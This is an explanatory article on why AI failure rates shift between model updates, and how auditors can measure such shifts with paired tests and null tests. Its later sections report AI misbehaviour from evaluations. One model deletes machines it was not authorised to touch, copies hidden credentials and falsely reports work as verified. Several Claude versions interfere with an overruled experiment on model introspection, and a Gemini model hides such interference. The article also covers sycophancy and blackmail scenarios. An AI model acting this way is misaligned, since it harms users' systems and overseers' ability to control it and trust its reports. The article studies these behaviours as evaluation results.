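# Model updates that lower failure rates without a known cause, and what they mean for audits

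## What changes in a model update and how failures are counted

AI companies often replace and adjust their language models, sometimes several times a year under the same product name. A failure found in one version may occur less often in the next, and the provider may not know why. Auditors, customers and regulators then have to decide how much the old finding still matters and how far to trust the new failure rate.

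In a hypothetical case, an auditor sends test requests to a pharmacy's online assistant and counts a failure whenever it names a dose without asking what other medicines the customer takes. The auditor reports a failure rate of 6%. The company that supplies the underlying model then releases a new version, and when the auditor repeats the test, the rate is 4%. Nobody at the pharmacy, the audit firm or the supplier can explain the drop.

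Someone who says that the assistant has improved may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that the measured failure rate fell. It did, though a small test can produce a gap of two points by chance. A stronger claim is that the rate in real use fell, so the pharmacy's customers get fewer bad answers than before. The strongest is that the supplier removed the cause. One of these claims can easily be true without the others. Customers may phrase their questions differently from the auditor and see no improvement. They may also get fewer bad answers because a new filter catches them, while the model behind it produces as many as before. A supplier can also remove one cause and barely change the rate, because something else produced most of the failures.

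In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the title phrase for a related problem, in which expert users cannot explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. They trace it to several sources: the information may not exist, it may be in documents the user cannot reach, or the user may have it but not understand it. The difference matters to the pharmacy because a supplier could be made to disclose a cause it is withholding, but not one it never found.

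### The layers of a deployed system

An AI assistant has several parts, and the provider can change any of them alone. One part is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn a text into a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Changing the weights most clearly makes a new model, but the provider can keep the old name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces how the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Providers can also alter weights without further training. Quantization, for instance, stores the numbers at lower precision to save memory and time, and it can change some answers. The hosting company Together AI states the precision at which it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which also hosts the model, does not.

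Post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Post-training also changes the weights, and a provider can redo it without training the model from scratch. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users excessively. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted on the developer Simon Willison's weblog, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. By then, GPT-4o had gone through five major updates under the same name.

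The system prompt is text that the provider places before every conversation. OpenAI's first repair to GPT-4o was a change to this prompt. On a Sunday night it removed the line "Try to match the user's vibe" and added an instruction to avoid flattery, and on Monday it began returning users to the older model. OpenAI later confirmed that the deleted line had not caused the fault. So for about a day ChatGPT ran on weights that still had the problem, with a prompt that, in OpenAI's account, reduced the harm. An auditor who tested it that Monday morning might have found a lower failure rate and drawn the wrong conclusion about its cause.

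Filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that inspect a request or an answer and may block it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that on 1 July 2026 the developer Anthropic put its model Fable 5 back into service with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure service by default applies a content filter to OpenAI models, and OpenAI's own programming interface (API) lacks that filter, so one model can have two failure rates depending on where a customer buys it. Routing determines which model gets a request. If a provider starts sending more of the questions that look easy to a cheaper model, the product's behaviour changes even though none of its models has changed. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied shows in its responses which route a request took.

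A model update can change the decoding settings, which govern how the software picks tokens from the model's predictions, and the limits on how much the model reasons before it answers. It can also change the tools around the model, which include search, stored memories of earlier chats, access to files, and the program that passes all this to the model and back. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had problems in several of these areas at once in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4 to make the interface feel quicker. On March 26 Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn. This "made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive", according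 to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). LeadDev reports that a line added to the system prompt on April 16 capped the text between tool calls at 25 words, and that Anthropic withdrew it four days later because coding quality had dropped. Users thought the model had got worse, but its weights had not changed at any point during these events.

The last layer is the serving software, which runs the model on the provider's chips and divides them among many customers. Facchini reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that these changes can alter the same model's output.

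### Snapshots, identifiers and two kinds of drift

A snapshot is one fixed set of trained weights, usually released under a dated name. An identifier is the name a customer's software uses to call a model. Some identifiers always refer to one snapshot, while others are aliases that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. Customers can't reliably tell the two apart by the form of the name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, always refers to one snapshot. All nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offer dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only two publish a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently refers to. No provider names the dated snapshot in its consumer chat products.

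Facchini distinguishes two ways a system can change while its name stays the same. In version drift, the provider changes how it serves a model, but the identifier still refers to the same model, as with Fable 5 and its new filter. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the identifier. For example, on 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced this in a changelog, but customers who didn't read it would have seen no sign of the change in the replies.

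Even a promise of fixed weights does not guarantee fixed behaviour. Anthropic promises not to update the weights behind a model identifier, but says on the same page that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally causing small differences in behaviour. In ordinary software, a customer usually chooses when to adopt a new version of a component and can test it first. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that hosted language models differ because their behaviour may change with no new version to adopt.

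An outsider often cannot tell the two kinds of drift apart. Facchini tested OpenAI's dated snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and again a year later, with byte-identical prompts, and found a different overall pattern of bias in its investment decisions. OpenAI could have changed how it served the model or replaced the model without saying so. The outputs are consistent with both explanations, and Facchini claims only that what the identifier returned had changed. It is hard to know how common such changes are. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 model services over more than four months, which found 37 likely changes using a deliberately strict threshold. All but three involved models with openly published weights, which one would have expected to be the most stable.

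### What a failure rate is made of

A failure rate is the share of trials in which a system does some defined unwanted thing. To know what was measured one needs four items: the behaviour counted, the population of inputs, the conditions of the run, and the grader that decides whether an answer counts as a failure. In symbols, let D be the population of inputs, c the conditions, and p(x, c) the probability that the grader marks the answer to input x as showing the behaviour. Then

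rate(D, c) = the average of p(x, c) over all inputs x in D.

An auditor estimates this number by drawing inputs from D, running the system on them under c, and counting the failures. Changing any of the four items can change the number even if the system stays the same.

The choice of which behaviour to measure can even reverse an audit's conclusion. In Facchini's audit, models read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much, while the founder's name and university varied. DeepSeek's older model funded graduates of elite universities about 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor a year later did so about 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the gap in the amount shrank from about 30,000 euros to about 9,000. Someone who tracked only the amounts would have reported that favouritism was decreasing.

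The failure rate also depends on the mix of inputs. Anthropic reported in 2026, in a figure Willison also quotes, that Claude was sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear) in 9% of conversations where people asked for personal guidance. The rate was 38% for conversations about spirituality and 25% for those about relationships. A test split evenly between those two subjects would therefore give about 31% for the same model on the same days. Most of the gap between a test and real use comes from differences like this, so the pharmacy cannot infer its customers' experience directly from the auditor's 4%.

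The conditions include the system prompt, the settings, the available tools, the length of the conversation and the date, and they are hard to keep the same. Facchini sent single messages with no system prompt and set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to 0.7 wherever a provider allowed it. Claude's temperature could not be set. The Gemini models reasoned before answering, and this could not be switched off, while the DeepSeek successor ran with its reasoning disabled.

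The grader may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Anthropic's figure came from an automatic classifier that checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged and praised ideas in proportion to their merit. A stricter standard for any of these would have given a different percentage. The count also depends on how malformed responses are handled. Of Facchini's 248,400 responses, 251 broke the required format. For one model, these were concentrated among certain kinds of founder, so discarding them would have biased its result, though only slightly. But if an auditor handled malformed responses differently between two runs, that alone could produce a drop from 6% to 4%.

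### Why the same input can pass once and fail the next time

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software normally draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A different draw early in an answer can change the rest of it. So the pharmacy's assistant may ask about other medicines on Tuesday and omit the question on Wednesday, even though nothing has changed.

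Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, the same request can produce different outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to batching. A server handles several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size changes how the software splits up its additions, and because computers round numbers as they add them, the order of addition affects the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The same request can therefore end up with slightly different probabilities at noon and at midnight. Many engineers had blamed the parallel processors for finishing their sums in an unpredictable order, but the Lab repeated one large multiplication a thousand times on such a processor and got the same answer to the last bit.

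This is usually harmless, but when two tokens are nearly tied for most probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on several kinds of chip and found it negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and substantial for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The effect should therefore be largest on requests that the model could easily answer in more than one way. It also affects the grader if the grader is a language model. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists model graders and regression suites (tests that engineers rerun after each change) among the practices that wrongly assume a prompt always yields the same answer.

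A failure rate of 6% can mean that six requests in a hundred fail every time, that every request fails 6% of the time, or something in between. An auditor can only tell which by running each request repeatedly. The difference matters after an update because if the same six requests always fail, the auditor can look for what they have in common, but if every request fails occasionally, there is no such group to examine.

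Variation of this kind can also hide a real fault. Anthropic later wrote that when complaints about Claude Code began in early March 2026, they were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback, and that its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems.

### What an audit is and who carries it out

Facchini defines an algorithmic audit as a test in which somebody who did not make the system measures its output and compares the result with a norm. The norm distinguishes an audit from plain measurement. For example, a pharmacy can judge a 4% rate of missed questions about medicines only once somebody has set how many it may tolerate. Usage is looser in practice. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "assessment" and includes internal work by the provider's auditors, business units and developers, as well as external work by independent auditors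 and certification bodies. It reports that external assessment is considered more reliable because the assessor is independent. Academic researchers also run audits, as Facchini's study shows, and the law sometimes requires the user of a system to commission one. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to obtain an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools.

Those employers, like the pharmacy, are typically responsible for a system whose main component someone else owns. The audit firm they hire usually has no access to the weights, filters or routing rules, and can only call the model by its identifier and read the replies. Its finding describes the deployed system on the days of the test. The supplier can change the model the following week without telling the employer or the audit firm. How long anyone may rely on the finding is partly a legal question.

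## How failure rates have risen and fallen between versions

It also depends on how often a failure persists through the next few versions of a model and how often new failures appear. Researchers now have some evidence on both.

### Fifty findings, tested again

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), from Stanford University, makes the broadest comparison. It repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. The findings range from sycophancy and cultural bias to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) and poor use of long documents. For one of them, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and searched for every work it cited. They found that 55% of the references were fake. Queen and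 Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely invent references, though some models still do.

For each finding they measured the effect in the newer models and fitted a trend line to the results by release date. They then compared the line's value at the end of September 2026 with the original result:

e = fitted effect on 30 September 2026 ÷ effect in the original paper.

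An e of 1 means the effect is as strong as ever, and an e of 0 means it is gone. Queen and Zou call a finding expired if e is one fifth or less. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted, and 3 had grown stronger.

An expired failure may still be common enough to matter. If the effect is measured as the share of references that are fake, a failure that started at 55% expires at 11%, or about one reference in nine, which few librarians would be happy with. The trend line is also fitted to the results of many models, so a finding can expire while the effect stays strong in some of them.

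UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises an article in Nature about the work, says the findings were published between late 2022 and late 2025 and took about 16 months on average to expire, though the time varied widely. Models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematical problems about six weeks after researchers described the habit, but they kept describing Black women as resilient disproportionately often for more than three years. The average covers only findings that have expired. The other 28 have not, and some may never expire, so 16 months is too short an estimate for a finding picked at random from the fifty.

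The failures that disappeared were mostly inabilities, such as failing to count letters, do arithmetic in unusual number bases or find a fact in the middle of a long text. Preferences and judgments were more likely to persist. The three effects that grew stronger are models' preference for their own writing when they act as judges, their tendency to praise whatever the user likes, and a skew in the numbers they give when asked for a random one. Newer models are thus more sycophantic in their praise, but they are much less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it.

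This kind of comparison can show when a change happened but not why, because developers change the model's size, training data, post-training and safety rules between releases, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The failures that disappeared were mostly inabilities. General progress could explain this, but so could developers working through a list of embarrassing examples, and the pattern fits both explanations equally well.

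The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the prompts come from well-known papers, some more than three years old, and later training data may contain both the prompts and discussion of the right answers. A model trained on a hundred articles about the number of r's in "strawberry" can give the right number without having become any better at counting. Repeating the original prompt makes the comparison with the old paper fair, but it also makes it impossible to tell whether the model has improved at the task or only learned the answer.

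The sample is also biased. Widely cited findings tend to be striking, and a striking result is somewhat likely to look smaller when repeated, even if nothing has changed. More importantly, the sample can't include failures that nobody had noticed by late 2025. For example, the list *Rare LLM behaviours* records that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 increasingly put goblins, gremlins and similar creatures into their metaphors, which no paper from 2023 could have reported. So the count of 22 expired findings against three stronger ones doesn't mean that models lose failures seven times as fast as they gain them.

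Queen and Zou published the work as a web page without peer review. The blogger Stephen Turner approves of this in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026), arguing that the results would probably have been out of date after months of review. His argument is reasonable, but no referee has checked the fifty reconstructions, each of which involves choices about how to turn an old experiment into a single ratio.

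A long-run decline can also hide a temporary rise in failures. Fabricated citations were less common in 2026 than in 2023, but in September 2025 Nature's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025) reported that new reasoning models across the industry tended to hallucinate (state false things as fact) more than their predecessors, with the exception of GPT-5. A customer who moved from an ordinary model to a reasoning model before then may well have seen more errors after the update.

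### Fewer failures per answer, more failures in the world

Even a real and lasting fall in the failure rate may not reduce the harm. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues scanned about 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that don't exist. They found that the rate of such references had risen more than twelvefold since 2023, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, even as the newer models in Queen and Zou's study almost stopped inventing them. According to UA.News, Topaz attributes the rise to many more people writing with language models, not all of whom use the newest ones. The number of fake references depends on the failure rate, the number of requests and how carefully authors check the results. A model update directly changes only the failure rate, and only for people who get the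 update.

Scientific findings about old versions also stay in circulation. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) cites a study on the ethics of AI therapy that tested GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, many of which were outdated by the time the article appeared. Turner found an April 2026 paper that used answers from GPT-4o to conclude that doctoral students beat generative AI on written questions. Such a result may not hold for current models, but it would be a mistake to assume that it doesn't, since more than half of the fifty findings still had at least some noticeable effect.

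An overall score can improve while the most serious failure hardly changes. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues took 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked ChatGPT ten times per hypothesis whether the research supported it. The Brighter Side's *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* reports that accuracy rose from 76.5% in mid-2024, with GPT-3.5, to 80% in mid-2025, with GPT-5 mini. The share of hypotheses that ChatGPT got right all ten times also rose, from 66.3% to 72.9%. But it recognised only 13.6% of the unsupported hypotheses in the first year and 16.4% in the second, so the update offered almost nothing to someone using ChatGPT to catch unsupported claims. Cicek's team attributed this to the model's tendency to confirm whatever statement it receives, which would explain why the failure persisted but not why the other results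 improved.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

James Zou had encountered the difficulty of interpreting such changes three years earlier, when he, Lingjiao Chen and Matei Zaharia published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* in July 2023. The paper compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks including mathematical problems, sensitive questions and writing code. In the abstract, which jpluimers (2024) reproduces in *Autumn 2023 research*, they complain that nobody outside OpenAI could tell when or how it updated these services. GPT-4 appeared to have become much worse at recognising prime numbers, and the share of its programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had damaged its best model, and the essay *Yes, the models got dumber* still cites the figures as evidence of this.

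Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, looked at how the tests worked. The prime-number test contained only primes, so a model that always answers "prime" scores close to 100% and a model that always answers "composite" scores close to zero, even if neither checks any of the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this was roughly what had happened, with the March version nearly always guessing one way and the June version the other. The code test had a similar flaw. The newer version tended to wrap its code in the marks that a chat window uses to format a program, and the test tried to run the whole answer, marks included, so a correct program could fail. In slides from October of that year, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that GPT-4 now responded differently to certain prompts, so users needed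 slightly different wording to get the same results.

In their revised paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, and it scored 84% in March and 51% in June. A model that answered "prime" every time, or "composite" every time, would score 50%. The June score therefore supports the critics, but the March score is harder for them to explain, because with the paper's prompt the March version did better than a fixed guess. The revised paper attributes part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step before answering. It also describes the coding result as an increase in formatting mistakes, which is a much narrower claim than a decline in programming skill.

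GPT-4 could probably still identify primes in June if asked in the right way. But a business whose software sent the old prompt, or ran the model's code without removing the formatting marks, had a higher failure rate on the day of the update. It was a mistake to treat that rate as a measure of the model's ability. A falling failure rate calls for the same caution, because a change in how the model usually responds can look like a repaired fault, just as it can look like lost ability.

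OpenAI's critics never found out the cause. The guesses in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* include that fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) meant to make GPT-4 safer also made it less talkative about prime numbers, or that the new training data was of lower quality. The paper's general conclusion, as quoted in the law firm Foley's *Changes to ChatGPT's Behavior Over Time*, was that the behaviour of the same service can change substantially in a short time, so users need to monitor it continuously. That conclusion held up better under criticism than the paper's examples did.

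Complaints of decline still follow most launches. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) tested for one, starting two and a half days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. NinjaHawk first tried 2,336 questions four times each, and the model got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong. Such questions are poor at detecting small changes, so he kept 78 that the model sometimes solved and sometimes missed, and asked them every day. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last. The final drop of 1.5 points, with a standard error of 1.8, is well within chance. It is also compatible with a true fall of up to about five points on these borderline questions, so the results rule out a collapse but not a slight decline. This is one person's project on one model, but he chose his threshold in advance, unlike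 many users who complain.

### One update, two directions: GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

An update can reduce one failure and increase another, as DeepSeek's did in Facchini's audit of investment decisions. OpenAI's system card, the document of test results that a developer publishes with a new model, shows the same pattern between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) goes through the card section by section in *GPT-5.6*. In tests on ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found modest reductions in several kinds of dishonest behaviour, chiefly the two most common, hiding uncertainty and misrepresenting what work the model has completed. In simulated coding work, where the model takes many steps with access to files and machines, Sol went beyond what the user had asked for more often than earlier models had.

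In one of OpenAI's examples, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. It couldn't find machines with those names, so it deleted three others without asking, killing the processes running on them. In another, the model needed access to some cloud files, so it searched hidden caches for login credentials and copied them to a different computer. OpenAI stresses that the absolute number of such cases is low. thezvi puts the rate of the more serious restriction-breaking at about 0.25% of coding tasks and doesn't consider that low, since many people now leave these agents to work unsupervised.

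OpenAI attributes the coding failures to eagerness to finish the task and a permissive reading of instructions, in which anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden counts as allowed. This usefully describes the behaviour but doesn't explain why GPT-5.5's successor oversteps more often, since GPT-5.5 was also built to finish tasks. An explanation would have to identify what OpenAI changed in training, which the passages thezvi quotes don't do. They also give no reason for the fall in misreported work.

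One or both changes may reflect how the failures were graded rather than how the model behaved. OpenAI's graders judge misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The card also compares how well that reasoning reveals different failures, and according to thezvi, it had become more revealing about destructive actions and less revealing about false promises. Graders would therefore tend to catch more of the first and fewer of the second even if the model did both exactly as often as before, which is the pattern OpenAI reported. The shift in legibility may be far too small to account for the results, but the published rates aren't enough to rule it out.

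The setting also matters, because misreporting fell in chat while overstepping rose in coding. OpenAI's coding examples include a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say an equation had been computed and verified when it knew it had not. A programmer who heard that the new model is more honest about completed work might therefore see no improvement. thezvi also questions the card's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol repeats fewer of the hallucinations users have reported. If those reports came from people using GPT-5.5, the test consists of questions chosen because the old model failed them, and almost any other model would look better on it.

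### Four versions of Claude in one scenario

A single change between two versions is easy to mistake for a trend. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and elsewhere, provide a longer series in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They placed models in invented workplaces and looked for harmful actions. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company, on a project that will remove a trained model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has already objected, and the project lead has overruled it. An automated auditor ran the scenario 20 times with each model, and GPT-5.5 read the transcripts and recorded whether the agent had blocked or altered the experiment without permission.

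| Claude version | Runs with an unauthorised intervention | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 22% to 61% |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 43% to 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 3% to 30% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 11% to 47% |

The intervals are calculated from the counts with the Wilson formula, which the study also uses, and show how far chance alone could move each rate. Only the drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is clearly too large to be due to chance. The rises before and after it could be noise, as could the difference between the first version and the last. An auditor who compared only Opus 4.6 and 4.7 would have reported a large improvement, while one who compared only 4.5 and 4.8 couldn't have told whether the rate had changed.

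Claude intervened openly each time, telling the team what it had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. A change from open to hidden interference would be a serious deterioration, but it wouldn't show up in the table's rates, which count both.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these numbers, partly because of how they developed the scenario. They adjusted it while testing a few models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and kept the details that produced interesting failures. Those details may not affect other models in the same way. Opus 4.7 may be less inclined to interfere, or it may interfere if the scenario is slightly different. The tuning can't fully explain the pattern, since Opus 4.6 intervened more often than Opus 4.5, but it makes a low rate in a later model hard to interpret.

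The study gives no cause for the fall. By contrast, Anthropic set out to reduce the behaviour in the previous year's blackmail scenarios and has since reported substantial progress. A low count in this scenario is also not clearly good news, because an agent can avoid unauthorised interventions by doing whatever it is told. In another scenario from the newer study, GPT-5.5 obediently helped a company founder mislead his investors about a payment to himself.

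## Measuring the difference between two versions

Twenty runs per model were enough to show a fall from 65% to 10% in that scenario. Most failures that auditors look for are rarer, and most updates change their rates by less. To find out whether the pharmacy assistant's failure rate really fell from 6% to 4%, an auditor needs about a thousand test cases and should run both versions on the same ones.

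### A thousand requests, two versions

Suppose the auditor sends the same 1,000 requests once to each version. The old version fails 60 of them and the new version fails 40. Because every request went to both versions, the auditor can sort the requests into four groups: those failed by both versions, by only the old one, by only the new one, and by neither.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
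|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 925 | 15 | 940 |
| Old version fails | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The 925 requests that both versions pass and the 25 that both fail cancel out. The difference comes entirely from the other 50:

difference = (35 − 15) ÷ 1,000 = 2.0 percentage points.

A different thousand requests of the same kind would give a slightly different number, and the standard error measures how much it would typically vary. To find it, score a request +1 if only the old version failed it, −1 if only the new version did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference, 0.02. The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, or 0.05 − 0.0004 = 0.0496. Then

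paired standard error = √(0.0496 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0070, or 0.70 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the fall is somewhere between about 0.6 and 3.4 points.

An auditor who had kept only the totals would have to treat the two versions as if they had answered separate sets of requests. The two variances then add up:

unpaired standard error = √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0097.

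This gives an interval from about 0.1 to 3.9 points, which only just excludes zero. Pairing helps because a request that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. Here 25 requests fail in both versions, whereas only two or three would if the versions failed independently. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that pairing lowers the variance whenever two models agree to some extent on which questions are hard. In this example it cuts the variance almost in half. Without pairing, the auditor would need about 1,900 requests per version to be equally precise.

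McNemar's test, a standard test for tables like this one, uses only the 50 requests on which the versions disagree. If the update had left the overall failure rate alone, each of the 50 would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like a coin toss. The statistic is

(35 − 15)² ÷ (35 + 15) = 8.0.

If the two versions don't really differ, chance produces a statistic above 3.84 about once in twenty tests and one of 8.0 or more about once in two hundred. The same percentages on 200 requests would mean 7 against 3 and a statistic of 1.6, which chance could easily produce. Miller recommends working out beforehand whether a test is large enough to answer the question. If the failure rate truly fell by two percentage points and the versions disagreed this often, an auditor would need about 980 requests for an 80% chance of a statistic above 3.84. For a fall of one point, the auditor would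 need about 3,900.

### Failures that come and go

The overall failure rate fell, but the old version passed 15 of the 40 requests that the new version failed. Each request ran only once, so the old version may sometimes fail some of those 15 too, and the auditor can't yet attribute them all to the update.

A simple check is to run the old version a second time and compare the two runs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test and likens it to weighing the same object twice before trusting a scale. If the old version's second run fails 14 requests that its first run passed, then 15 new failures after the update are not evidence that the update broke anything. Random variation would still not explain the overall fall in failures, because it moves about as many requests one way as the other, and here 35 requests went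 from failing to passing while 15 went from passing to failing.

Published comparisons seldom include a null test, which compares a version with itself. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, warns that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Kaplan notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou came close to a null test in their study of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They questioned the same version again and found that its answers changed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. Variation of that size is unlikely to explain GPT-4's drop in accuracy on prime numbers.

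Running each request several times also makes the average more precise. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. Repeated runs reduce only the second part. In his example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, running each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. Repeated runs can't cut the variance by more than two thirds in this example, so reducing it further requires more questions.

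Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but Miller advises against it unless zero is the setting of interest. At zero, a model that got one request right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time will nearly always get the first right and the second wrong. In one of his examples, this triples the part of the variance that repeated runs can't remove. An auditor who tests at zero is also measuring a different system from the one the pharmacy's customers use.

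Finding out which individual cases have changed requires repeated runs. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested two pairs of small open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, but results changed by more than the estimated noise on 560 questions, improving on 306 and worsening on 254. On half of these 560, the share of correct answers moved by at least 90 percentage points. Qwen 3 did better in physics, economics and psychology but worse in law, so a law firm that upgraded because of the higher average would have chosen the model that was less accurate on law questions.

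For the other pair, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Cacioli also compared the ten-run results with a single run of each version at temperature zero. The single-run comparison flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them had not reliably changed by the ten-run measure. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had. These figures depend on using the same threshold for every question. For this pair, a shift of two answers in ten counts as reliable, yet a question that both versions get right half the time will shift by at least that much in about half of all comparisons by chance. Some of the 179 "missed" changes are therefore probably noise, and ten runs are too few to distinguish real changes from noise on questions that the versions get right about half the time.

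Random failures are most misleading when an auditor re-tests only the cases that failed before. Suppose each of 1,000 cases fails 5% of the time at random, and about 50 fail in the first run. The provider then announces an update that changes nothing, and the auditor runs those 50 cases again. Each still has a 5% chance of failing, so two or three fail and about 95% look fixed. If the auditor ran all 1,000 again, about 50 would fail, nearly all of them different from the first 50.

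Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases that someone selects for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one next time, because luck contributed to the selection and does not carry over. How strong the effect is depends on how the failures are distributed. If p is a case's own probability of failing, then on an unchanged model

share of first-run failures that fail again = average of p² ÷ average of p.

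When every p is 5%, this gives 5%. When a fixed group of cases always fails and the rest never do, it gives 100%, and re-testing the failures is sound. Real systems are probably somewhere in between. With 30 cases that always fail and 970 that fail 2% of the time, about 49 would fail in the first run, and about 19 of those would look fixed in the second.

Cacioli's results show the pattern too. Of the 454 questions that the old Llama version rarely got right, 163 improved and none got worse. Of the 187 it nearly always got right, 105 got worse and none improved. Sorting questions by their old score and then measuring the change would produce some of this even if the update had done nothing. Cacioli accepts this but points out that regression to the mean can't explain why one model family got worse in physics and the other in law. thezvi's objection to OpenAI's test of user-reported hallucinations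 is also partly about regression to the mean.

An auditor can avoid the problem by re-running the whole set, including the cases that passed. If only the known failures are available, the auditor can run them several more times on the old version to see how many would have "disappeared" without any update. This is only possible before the provider retires the old version.

### Rare failures and clean results

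Serious failures are often rare, so a re-test often finds none. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant recommends a dangerous dose in 1% of conversations. After an update, the auditor runs 100 conversations and sees no dangerous dose. If the update changed nothing, the probability of this result is still 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the update fixed the problem.

What a clean result does give is an upper limit on the rate. The auditor looks for the rate p at which n clean runs in a row would have only a 5% chance:

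(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The 3 in 3 ÷ n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A hundred clean runs therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and below 0.1% about 3,000. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) reports that one of its statistical procedures made no errors in 2,000 simulated audits, and puts that procedure's error rate at no more than 0.184%, where 3 ÷ n would give 0.15%. The paper's bound is higher because it uses a two-sided interval, which leaves only a 2.5% chance at the upper end, so the 3 becomes about 3.7.

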